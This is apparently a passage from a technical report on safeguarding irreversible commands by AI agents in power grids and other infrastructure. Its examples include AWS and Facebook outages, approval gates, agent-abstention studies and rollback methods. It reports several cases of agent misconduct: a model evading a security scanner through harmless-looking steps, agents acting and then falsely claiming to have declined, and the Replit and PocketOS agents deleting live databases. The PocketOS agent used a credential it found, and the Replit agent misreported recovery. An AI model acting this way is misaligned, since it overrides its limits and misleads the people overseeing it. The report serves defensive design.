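### When the approval is out of date

Even accurate evidence can go out of date before anyone acts on it. This happened on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in software that updates the internet address of its DynamoDB database service. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB.

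AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly wrote plans listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program applied the plans, so that the others could continue if one failed. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of the disruption, one copy fell far behind. The plan numbers below are invented.

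| Step | Delayed copy | Another copy | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the current plan, which it is | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits and retries | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Applies plan 110 without checking again | Starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

With no plan in force, the database's address led nowhere, and new connections failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The automation could not repair the address either. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, explained why in a talk, for which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides an automatically generated transcript. Every update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that operators could reverse the update quickly. The replaced plan no longer existed, and the software couldn't handle that, so the update that would have fixed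 the address failed.

People had to step in, but many of their recovery tools relied on the program that had jammed. They found the cause by 12:38 a.m., repaired important internal tools by 1:15 and restored the address at 2:25. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes.

Some systems that depended on the address stayed down after it was corrected. The software that manages AWS's rental servers had lost contact with many of its machines while the database was unavailable. It tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that registrations expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management software in stages. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began, although the address had been wrong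 for only 2 hours and 37 minutes.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

Repeating a check just before execution, called *revalidation*, shortens the time in which an approval can become outdated, but conditions can still change after the second check. Software can prevent this by making the check and the change one indivisible operation, so that the change takes effect only if the condition still holds.

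AWS already made each address update in a single operation of this kind, but it checked the plan's age outside that operation. If the operation had required the plan in force to be older than the plan replacing it, the delayed copy could not have installed its plan. AWS disabled the automation worldwide while it fixed the fault. Howard said the fix was in place in every region by 28 October.

A gate that rejects a command after any change in the data would block far too many commands on a grid, where measurements change every few seconds. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that remove the reason for an action from other changes in the data. In its example, an agent plans to refund £80 under a limit of £100. The agent can still make the refund if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50 or if another worker has already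 made the refund.

Their prototype stores the conditions that justify each action and retests those that a change could affect. In 210,000 runs, it made the intended decision every time. A simpler gate, which rejected an action after any change, also prevented every harmful action but needlessly sent all 84,000 harmless actions back for replanning. The runs repeated only 15 different cases, with conditions that the researchers wrote, so the results show that the program follows its rules but not that it would have the right rules in practice.

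Two further tests show that this protection covers only the conditions the final operation tests. In one, the refund limit was stored in a different system from the order, and someone lowered it after the check. The final operation made all 100 forbidden refunds when it tested only the order, and none when it also tested the limit. In the other test, the researchers randomly removed the stored link to the one condition that should have stopped an action. With 10 per cent of the links missing, about 10 per cent of the harmful actions went ahead.

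Indivisible operations also prevent two commands from using the same spare capacity. Suppose a transformer can take another 5 MW, and two agents each ask to move 3 MW onto it. Each request is safe alone, but together they overload it by 1 MW. A gate will approve both if it checks them before carrying out either, but it will reject the second if it checks and carries out one request at a time.

A physical command is harder to protect, because no software operation can hold the load on a line steady while a breaker moves. The operator can instead set an expiry time for the approval. In the earlier example with two lines, opening line A leaves 95 MW on line B, which can carry 100 MW. If demand can rise by at most 2 MW a minute, the approval is valid for (100 − 95) / 2 = 2.5 minutes, and the breaker must finish opening within that time. This calculation doesn't cover a sudden event, such as the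 loss of the town's power station. A local device can keep testing conditions at the breaker until the command takes effect, as a synchronism relay does.

### Approvals for one exact action

The action a supervisor approves may also differ from the one that reaches the equipment. A supervisor who approves "reduce the load on the northern substation" may have considered only one of the several ways an agent could do it.

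In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a single-use approval called an *execution grant*. Before the gate evaluates an action, the agent must specify every detail that affects the outcome. For a breaker, this would include which breaker, whether to open or close it, and when. If the action passes, the gate can issue a grant for that action alone, which expires after a set time unless revoked sooner. When the agent uses the grant, the system rechecks the conditions and carries out the action in one indivisible operation. An agent with a grant to open breaker 12 by 14:05 can't use it to open breaker 21, or to open breaker 12 twice.

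In each of 100 trials of a small prototype for financial transfers, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. The basic design cancels a grant if any of the recorded evidence changes. For a grid, designers would need to record conditions such as "the transfer is below 100 MW" instead of exact readings, or almost every grant would lapse before anyone could use it.

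Neither revalidation nor a grant can show that the evidence is true. A falsified voltage reading that stays the same will pass every recheck. Wu and colleagues also leave it to whoever installs the system to ensure that the equipment carries out the action as approved and that there is no other way to operate it. An agent with the password to a substation's maintenance port, for example, could open the breaker without a grant.

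### When the check itself is defective

A bug in a check can let a harmful action through even when the check's evidence is correct and current. According to Facebook (2021), a command run during routine maintenance on 4 October 2021 disconnected all of the company's data centres. The command was meant to measure spare capacity on the network that connects them. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool kept it from stopping this one.

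An automatic response then made the failure worse. The servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes to themselves. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that this made the servers impossible to find, although they were still running. The outage lasted from about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time until the evening.

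The lost connections also hindered the repair. Facebook said the outage affected many of the internal tools its engineers used to diagnose problems. Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started* reports that engineers had to fix the network on site because they could not reach it remotely. Getting access took time, and they then had to restart services carefully. A command to reconnect the network would have been little use without a working route to the equipment. Operators can avoid this by keeping a separate recovery route and testing it with the main network switched off.

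Facebook never published the details of the bug, so it is unclear whether ordinary testing would have found it. Engineers can test a gate by sending harmful commands to a copy of it and counting how many get through. If the gate blocks all *n* commands, they can be 95 per cent confident that it approves fewer than about 3/*n* of harmful commands. For example, 300 blocked commands would give a limit of about 1 per cent. This holds only if the test commands resemble the harmful commands that the gate will receive in use. A bug that affects one rare type of command could go undetected in thousands of tests of other types, so engineers should test every type separately, starting with those that can do the most damage.

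Engineers also have to repeat the tests when the software changes. After the AWS outage, Howard's team built a mathematical model of the address system and found that the original design was correct. The code had changed over the years and no longer matched the design, so a proof of the design alone would not have prevented the failure.

Designers often plan for a check that gives no answer but forget about one that gives a wrong answer. For example, the AWS support website would have let customers in if its account check had failed to respond. During the 2025 outage, the check returned invalid data instead, and the website locked out legitimate customers. A gate should normally block an irreversible command when a check doesn't respond, as Lyu and colleagues' prototype did in three tests. But this rule would not stop a harmful command that a defective check approves.

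A second check helps only if the same bug can't disable both checks, just as voting between relays works best when their errors are independent. Operators can also limit what any single command can do. Fred Cohen, a security researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, argued that no single act should have been able to cause the Facebook outage.

After its own outage, AWS planned a similar limit on how much capacity its software can remove when automatic tests fail. During the outage, these tests had wrongly marked healthy servers as faulty, and the software took them out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation. The limit would reduce the damage even if nobody knew why the tests were wrong.

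### When each step is safe but the sequence is not

Suppose a utility rotates power cuts among its customers. One feeder supplies a hospital with 30 minutes of battery power, so a gate limits each cut on that feeder to 15 minutes. Over an hour, control software cuts the feeder four times for 10 minutes each, leaving too little time between cuts for the batteries to recharge. The gate approves every command because each cut is under the limit. The batteries are empty by the end of the third cut, and the hospital has no power during the fourth.

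*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) gives a similar example from a 5G phone network. An AI agent repeatedly takes capacity from the part of the network reserved for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but together the changes prevent the service from recovering within the required time. The example is hypothetical and involves no attacker. The paper sets out research problems and doesn't test a solution.

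A gate can catch the hospital problem by keeping a running total of recent cuts, subtracting any recharging, and rejecting the fourth command because the batteries have no time left. The total makes the batteries' charge part of the state the gate checks, so an ordinary check of the next state can detect the danger. The designers have to know beforehand which quantities to track, and few would think of every customer's batteries. If two agents act through separate gates, the gates also need to share the total. Lotfi and Karim identify harm that arises across several agents as a gap in existing controls, which usually monitor one agent at a time.

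Asking a person to approve the last step may not help either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the harm may happen before the request reaches the approver, and that someone can manipulate an agent into a series of harmless-looking steps that ends at the approval. An approver who sees only "disconnect this feeder for 10 minutes" has no reason to refuse, but might notice the risk to the hospital if they also saw the record of the previous hour.

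An AI agent may also find such a sequence while pursuing its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in ways earlier tests had not revealed, which led the company to pause internal access. In one incident, the model got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded partly by monitoring whole sequences of actions, and later restored limited access.

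Monitoring a sequence prevents permanent harm only if it detects the danger before an irreversible step runs. If the third of five steps is irreversible, a monitor that detects the danger at the fourth can stop the fifth but can't undo the third. When the agent has a complete plan, the gate can test all five steps in order before allowing the first, and retest the remaining steps as conditions change. Many agents have no complete plan because they choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so the gate has to run a recoverability check before every step.

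## Can AI agents or human approvers be relied on to stop irreversible actions?

A faulty check does no harm if the agent never sends the harmful command, or if a person refuses to approve it. Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents hold back. The studies mostly used office and software tasks, such as cancelling bookings, deleting folders and editing configuration files, so they are indirect evidence about power stations and pipelines.

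### Agents that act first and object later

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a sound task and a copy with one defect, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and declines the defective one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25 per cent.

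They ran 17 language models in four harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| Model | Sound tasks completed | Defective tasks declined | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Being better at completing tasks did not make a model better at declining defective ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that declined defective tasks more reliably than it completed sound ones.

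Agents often failed even though they had the information they needed. Some tasks had defects that came to light only during the work, and in 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, a tool had returned the warning sign before the agent went ahead. Agents did best when their tools could not do the job, passing 67 per cent of those pairs on average. They did worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28 per cent. This is a poor result for control-room use, where conflicting measurements are routine.

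In 2.6 per cent of the runs on defective tasks, the agent carried out the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten of their runs on defective tasks that involved changing something. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An operator who relied on an agent's false claim to have declined might believe that a breaker was still closed after the agent had opened it. Operators therefore have to get the record of what happened from the equipment rather than the agent.

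In another 17.8 per cent of runs, the agent took no action but didn't explain why. This does less damage, but an operator may wait for a command that will never come.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents showed almost no extra caution when a task would change something. Half of the tasks asked for a change, such as sending an email, and half asked only for information. Agents refused 63 per cent of the defective tasks that asked for a change and 62 per cent of those that asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

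### What the agent's tools reveal

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) studied ambiguous requests, a common cause of wrong actions. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two passengers have that name. The agent has a search tool and a cancellation tool whose description warns that the action is permanent. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent cancelled a reservation without asking which one the user meant. They ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 older agents and on three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

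| What the search returned when two records matched | Older agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When only one record existed, the older agents acted in 80 per cent of runs and the newest in 96 to 100 per cent. The newest agents could therefore tell a safe request from an ambiguous one, provided the search indicated that another record existed.

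An agent can't be selectively careful without an observable sign of which case it is in. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking when one record exists, and α₂ the probability when two exist. If everything the agent is allowed to look up gives the same results in both cases, then α₁ = α₂. If the results differ slightly, then |α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of observations. Better reasoning can't overcome this limit, and neither can an instruction to take care, because it lowers both probabilities equally.

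An instruction can help when the evidence is available, but it can also stop agents from acting on clear requests. Zhao and colleagues told the agents to stop and ask if several records fitted the description. When the agents were shown a count of two, this cut the older agents' rate of acting from 54 to 9 per cent. With the same instruction, however, 16 of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of the requests for which only one record existed.

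Agents became more likely to cancel the wrong reservation when the user added that there was only one, even though the search had counted two. Among the 18 agents that acted most reliably on clear requests, the rate of wrong cancellations rose from 65 to 78 per cent. An agent on a grid could make a similar mistake if an operator asks it to open "the Northfield breaker" and says the substation has only one, and the equipment database returns the first of two.

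The researchers then told 13 of the older agents that the action could be undone at any time, and gave them a tool for undoing it. Several agents that had held back now acted more often. On requests with two parts, one of them ambiguous, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. This would have been reasonable if the agents had told the user about the second record in time to undo the action. But of the 12 agents that acted after a count of two matches, 11 mentioned another match in at most half of those runs.

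This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that agents are no more careful when a task changes something. The difference may be that Zhao and colleagues' tools had explicit labels showing whether the action was permanent. If so, the labels need to be right, because one that always described opening a breaker as reversible would encourage an agent to act even when cold load pickup or a customer's dead battery makes it irreversible.

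Changing the tool can be more effective than changing the agent. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, the older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. A search that withheld both accounts until the user gave a matching street address reduced wrong changes to zero, and agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer. That zero follows from the design, provided the user knows the address and answers truthfully. A control system could similarly require the breaker's unique number before accepting a command.

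### Giving in to a false accusation

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested whether agents protect their own work when it is already correct. In each of 365 tasks, the agent's work is wrongly blamed for a later fault. The agent can find records that support what it did, but it can't access the evidence that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The researchers measured the damage by replaying later events, such as visitors trying to connect to a website, on the system as the agent left it.

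Across 14 models running in the Claude Code harness, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a connection error. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it. Such cases made up a larger share of the damage by stronger models, while weaker models more often accepted that the blamed item was at fault before damaging it.

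Grok-4.5 caused damage in 27 per cent of runs in the Claude Code harness and 43 per cent in the OpenCode harness, so a model's safety test results in one harness may not apply in another.

Mao and colleagues then tested safeguards on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. One was a written rule requiring the agent to present new evidence before reversing or deleting verified work. Another was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. A third turned the gate on only when the agent's recent messages suggested that it was accepting blame or overlooking evidence.

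| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% |
| Written evidence rule | 17% | 13% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23% | 12% |
| Gate armed by warning signs | 19% | 11% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the share of runs with damage by about 72 per cent, even though agents still accepted blame in nearly a quarter of runs. The written rule did almost as well here, but it works only if the agent follows it.

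This result's main weakness is that every accusation in the test was false. A gate that blocked all corrections would have scored perfectly, so the figures don't measure how often these safeguards would stop an agent from repairing a real fault. On a grid, leaving a bad switching operation in place could be as harmful as reversing a good one.

*Designing for Doubt* describes an enforcement layer that blocks a command if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm a fact that the command depends on, or if nobody has authorised that exact step. The layer then asks the user, makes one limited check or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios with seven model families, it blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks usable. At the lower end of both ranges, the break-even loss in the earlier example would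 rise from $221,000 to about $1.5 million, mainly because of false blocks. Such a check would suit a few dangerous commands better than routine switching.

### From office tasks to physical plant

In these tests, the agent can usually stop and ask a question without causing harm. On a grid, an overloaded line keeps heating while the agent waits for an answer, so frequent abstention could be dangerous. The tests also contain far more defective requests than an operator would normally meet. Half of Liu and colleagues' tasks were defective, whereas a control room may go for weeks without a seriously harmful command. An agent that declines a fifth of sound tasks would waste far more time in a control room than the test results would indicate.

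The evidence also differs, since a folder's record shows whether it is empty, but a voltage reading can be late, wrong or falsified. Some differences favour infrastructure. A grid agent can have a short list of permitted commands and engineering software that predicts their effects. In Xia's simulation of one small grid, agents did better than the office results would suggest.

### Replit and PocketOS: agents that misjudged what they could undo

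In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. It then told him that the platform could not restore the database and that every version was gone. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work".

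Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known what recovery options were available. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback function that includes database changes. Either way, the agent was wrong about what was possible.

The error could have made the loss permanent. A user who believes the data are gone may stop looking for them or overwrite the only recoverable copy. An agent can turn a reversible mistake into an irreversible one by misreporting it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

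On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway.

The agent had no credential for this, so it searched for one. Raj reports in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, citing Crane's account, that it found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single command deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

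When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that only a test environment would be affected, and it called deleting a database volume the "most destructive, irreversible action possible". A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Railway recovered the data, so the deletion was not irreversible in the end.

According to Tom's Hardware, Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to cancel the same kind of deletion, but commands from software, including the agent's, took effect immediately. The company has since applied the delay to software commands too.

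Both incidents involved ordinary users and data that someone could restore. They can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody counts the uneventful sessions. But they show that a gate should not rely on the agent's own judgment of whether an action is reversible, and that an agent may use any credential it can find. In a substation, therefore, no password the agent can find should allow it to open a breaker directly.

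### What happens when a person has to approve

People also tend to trust automation too much, which is called *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People did better at the monitoring task without the aid. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag and followed some of its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

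People who have to dismiss many useless warnings may dismiss an important one too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the safety alerts they received when prescribing drugs. Many of these alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often correct.

Suppose an operator receives 20 approval requests per shift, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The operator will see a harmful request about once in 50 shifts. Reviewing each request properly takes five minutes, or 100 minutes per shift, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. If a proper review catches 90 per cent of harmful commands, but the operator properly reviews only half of the requests and approves the rest without checking them, the operator will catch only 45 per cent. With the other figures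 from the first break-even example, this doubles the break-even loss from $221,000 to about $442,000.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, consider how these problems apply to power grids, railways and air traffic control. Their article draws on workshops with infrastructure operators, not an experiment. They report that operators already face a heavy mental load from complex systems spread over many screens and tools, and that current AI decision aids often add monotonous monitoring, which makes people less engaged. They warn that a grid operator who trusts an AI recommendation too much might neglect a manual step needed to relieve an overloaded line, which could start a cascade of failures. They conclude that how far human oversight is feasible remains an open question.

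In two of the incidents described earlier, people had to decide under pressure. E.ON Netz staff in 2006 acted on an estimate that turned out to be wrong. In Texas in 2021, operators followed a threshold already written into their rules. Two incidents are too few to isolate the cause, but they suggest that people decide better in a hurry when someone has done the analysis beforehand.

### What an approver needs

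An approver needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If both rely on the same state estimate, the approver will probably accept whatever the agent proposes, as the conventional gate did in Xia's experiment. The BC Hydro crew found that skill and time don't help if the instrument is wrong. A useful approval screen for opening a line would therefore show readings from a separate set of meters beside the agent's prediction. It would also show what the agent could not confirm, as *Designing for Doubt* recommends.

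The approver also needs enough time. Mussi and colleagues use the term *Last Time To Decide* for the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. The approval screen could count down to that moment so nobody approves a good plan too late for it to work.

Approvers need the authority to refuse because a refusal often causes visible problems, while its benefit is uncertain. A blocked command may delay a repair or leave a customer without power, and no one sees the accident it prevented. If managers judge operators by speed, operators will approve requests quickly. A request must also reach someone who can object. In Merrimack Valley, the construction project could go ahead without approval from the department that maintained the gas regulators.

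Finally, the system needs a safe default for when nobody answers. Doing nothing suits many routine commands but would be disastrous when a collapsing grid needs to shed load. Engineers have to choose the default for each kind of command in advance, based on which outcome people could still fix. The table gives some examples.

| Command | Time to decide | What a person approves | If nobody answers |
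|---|---|---|---|
| Open a line for planned repairs | Hours | The command itself | The line stays in service |
| Move customers off a slowly warming transformer | Tens of minutes | The command itself | The request goes to a second operator, then a tested transfer plan runs |
| Connect a generator to the grid | Less than a second for the closing itself | The attempt; a synchronism device chooses the moment | The breaker stays open |
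| Shed load when frequency reaches 59.3 Hz | Less than a second | The relay settings, months earlier | The relay disconnects customers |

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

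These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every command. Its right to reverse an output is of limited use when the harm is already permanent, so effective oversight of an irreversible command would have to come before execution. The Act's scope is also unclear in some cases. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that detects dangerous pressure in a water main would probably qualify, while one that plans everyday dispatch might not.

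In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (the hardware and software that controls physical equipment). It holds people responsible for safety and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also recommends that operators keep a way of running the equipment if the AI fails, and warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would then need.

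### When a person should have the final say

Some researchers and operators want a person to approve every critical action. Picault and Goubet take this view of agents connected to the French grid operator's software, and the dispatch agent in Xiong'an works this way. The agent studies support this view, since even the best model failed about 40 per cent of Liu and colleagues' pairs. Approval also makes someone clearly responsible. But a person can't review a command that must take effect within a second, and a long stream of harmless requests wears down the approver's attention. A strict rule would also block urgent load shedding whenever the approver was away.

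Automatic enforcement avoids both problems. The rules that Mylonas and colleagues placed outside their language model held in every run and added only milliseconds. Mao and colleagues' gate prevented most damage even when the agent had accepted false blame. Software applies the same test to the thousandth command as to the first, but it checks only for problems its designers anticipated, and it repeats any error in its data or code. For example, an experienced operator might know that a crew is still working on a line that the database lists as clear.

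The remaining position is to require human approval only where there is time for a proper review, and to rely on automatic rules elsewhere. This fits the evidence best, because people help most when they have separate information and time to use it. An automatic check can still run first on every command, so that people get fewer requests and don't have to review obvious errors. When there is no time for approval, people approve the rule, its settings and its limits in advance, as they already do for relays.

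This arrangement depends on sorting commands correctly, and a wrong command can do the most harm in urgent situations. If an agent could label its own command urgent, it could avoid approval, and so could an attacker who misled it. The gate therefore has to calculate the time remaining from measurements that the agent can't alter. When those measurements are missing or contradict each other, the gate should use the default that engineers chose for that command.

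## Can actions be made easier to undo?

A gate reduces the number of wrong commands that reach the equipment. Designers can also reduce the loss *L* from those that get through by changing an action so that people can undo more of it. Zhai and colleagues argue that an AI agent's work becomes easier to undo only if someone changes the tools, for example by adding a cancel function, or moves the irreversible steps later in the job.

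Suppose a job has five steps, one of them irreversible, and each of the other four has a 5 per cent chance of failing and ending the job. If the irreversible step comes first, there is an 18.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that the job fails after that step has been taken, compared with zero if it comes last. A technician replacing a relay's software can reduce this risk by installing and testing the new version before erasing the old one.

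### Saving the earlier state

The simplest way to make a data change reversible is to copy the data first and restore the copy if the change was wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay about recovering from AI agents' mistakes, lists several variants. A journal records each operation before it runs, so that people know what to reverse. Versioning keeps every earlier version of the data. A read-only backup survives even if the agent destroys the original, which would have helped PocketOS, which lost its database and backups to the same command.

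With delayed deletion, the software hides an item at once but erases it only after a set time, so it can be restored until then. If people notice 80 per cent of wrong deletions within two days and 99 per cent within thirty, extending the delay from two days to thirty cuts permanent losses from 20 in 100 wrong deletions to one. The main drawback is that hidden items take up storage until they are erased.

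A control room can save switch positions and generator settings and restore them later. Restoring the settings does not recover a customer's spoiled batch or the charge in a battery.

### Trying a change on a small part first

In a staged rollout, engineers install a change on one device, watch it for a while, then extend the change to ten devices and finally to the rest. If the change is bad, it affects only the first devices. Staging doesn't undo anything by itself, so engineers usually combine it with a saved copy.

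The trial has to last long enough to reveal the fault. If a fault has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each device each day, a trial on one device for one day has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A trial on ten devices for ten days has a 63 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the fault appears independently on each device and each day.

Some faults won't appear in any small trial. Microsoft's defective fix ran for more than three months before it met the load that exposed it. In the 2024 Virginia event, the trouble came from many data centres moving to backup power at once after three voltage dips. A test at one site would have shown it moving safely.

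### Reverting a change unless someone confirms it

An engineer logs in to a router at a remote pumping station and adds a rule to block outside traffic, but she gets the address range wrong and blocks her own connection too. She can no longer reach the router to remove the rule, so normally someone would have to drive there.

NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, offers a *confirmed commit*, a change that the device reverses automatically unless it is confirmed before a deadline. On Juniper's routers the default deadline is ten minutes, according to the company's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*.

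| Time | Engineer | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Sends the change as a confirmed commit | Keeps the old configuration, applies the new one and starts a ten-minute timer |
| 14:00 to 14:10 | Has lost her connection and can't confirm | Runs with the faulty rule |
| 14:10 | Waits | Reloads the old configuration |
| 14:11 | Reconnects and corrects the rule | Accepts the connection |

According to the standard, as reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a device must also restore the old configuration if the engineer's session ends or the device restarts before the deadline. The engineer can mark the change as persistent so that it survives the end of her session, but a restart before the deadline still reverses it.

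This works because the router stores the old configuration and the instruction to reload it before anything goes wrong. In the Facebook outage, by contrast, engineers had to get into the data centres to repair the network.

The timer restores the router's settings but not the ten minutes of lost traffic. If the router carries alarms from a tank that could overflow in six minutes, the timer has to be set for less than that, perhaps three minutes, while still giving the engineer time to test the change.

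A confirmation also covers only what the engineer tested. An AI agent that confirmed every change automatically would remove the protection, so confirmation should depend on a test from outside the router, such as checking whether the control room still receives the station's alarms.

The same timer could be dangerous on a circuit breaker. Ten minutes after an operator opens a line, a crew may be working on it, or the grids on its two sides may have drifted out of step. Automatic reversion is safe only if the equipment can still return to its earlier state without causing harm when the timer runs out.

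### Compensating in reverse order

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) devised the saga, which splits a long database transaction into steps and uses compensating steps if one fails. A transaction that lasted for hours held its data and made shorter ones wait, but the shorter ones could run between a saga's steps. Other users may therefore act on partial results before a later step fails, so compensation can lead to an acceptable outcome without restoring the exact starting point.

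The compensating steps normally run in reverse order. In the earlier example of a town supplied by two lines, an operator prepares line A for repair in three steps:

1. Start the town's power station, which cuts the transfer over the two lines from 140 to 95 MW.
2. Open line A.
3. Connect line A to earth so that the crew can work safely.

The crew then finds that it has brought the wrong part. To undo the job, the operator removes the earth connection, closes line A and shuts down the power station. Shutting down the station first would put 140 MW on line B, which can carry 100. Closing line A before removing the earth connection would cause a short circuit. Each step relied on conditions the previous one created, so the operator has to undo the steps in reverse order.

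Compensating steps can contain mistakes too, so the design for companies' software agents proposed in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) includes automated tests of these steps before a plan runs.

An agent may not need to undo a whole series of actions when a user changes an instruction midway. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed, then goes back to just before that action and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent wasted about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

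### Physical counterparts

Operators already restore a cold feeder in stages, one block at a time, because cold load pickup makes demand uncertain. If the first block draws more than they expected, they can disconnect only that block.

A *ramp limit* restricts how fast a generator's output may change. Suppose a generator is producing 100 MW and an agent orders 300 MW by mistake. With a limit of 5 MW a minute, an operator who notices after four minutes finds an excess of 20 MW instead of 200, and needs four more minutes to remove it. The total unwanted energy is *r* · *t*², where *r* is the ramp limit and *t* is the time before someone notices, so in this case it is 5 × 4² = 80 megawatt-minutes, or about 1.3 MWh. Noticing in half the time would cut the energy to a quarter. But the limit also slows correct commands. If the grid urgently needed another 200 MW, the generator would take 40 minutes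 to supply it.

An operator can test an action by doing a small part of it first, such as moving a valve by 2 per cent to see whether the flow responds as predicted. Xia's gate did something similar when it tried out part of a change in export limits. Such tests work poorly when the effect appears suddenly. In Merrimack Valley, partly closing the link between the two gas mains might have revealed nothing, because gas could still have flowed through the gap.

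Spare equipment, such as a transformer kept in store, shortens an outage without reversing the damage.

| Method | Does it restore the earlier state? | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | Yes, for whatever the copy covers | Effects outside the copy |
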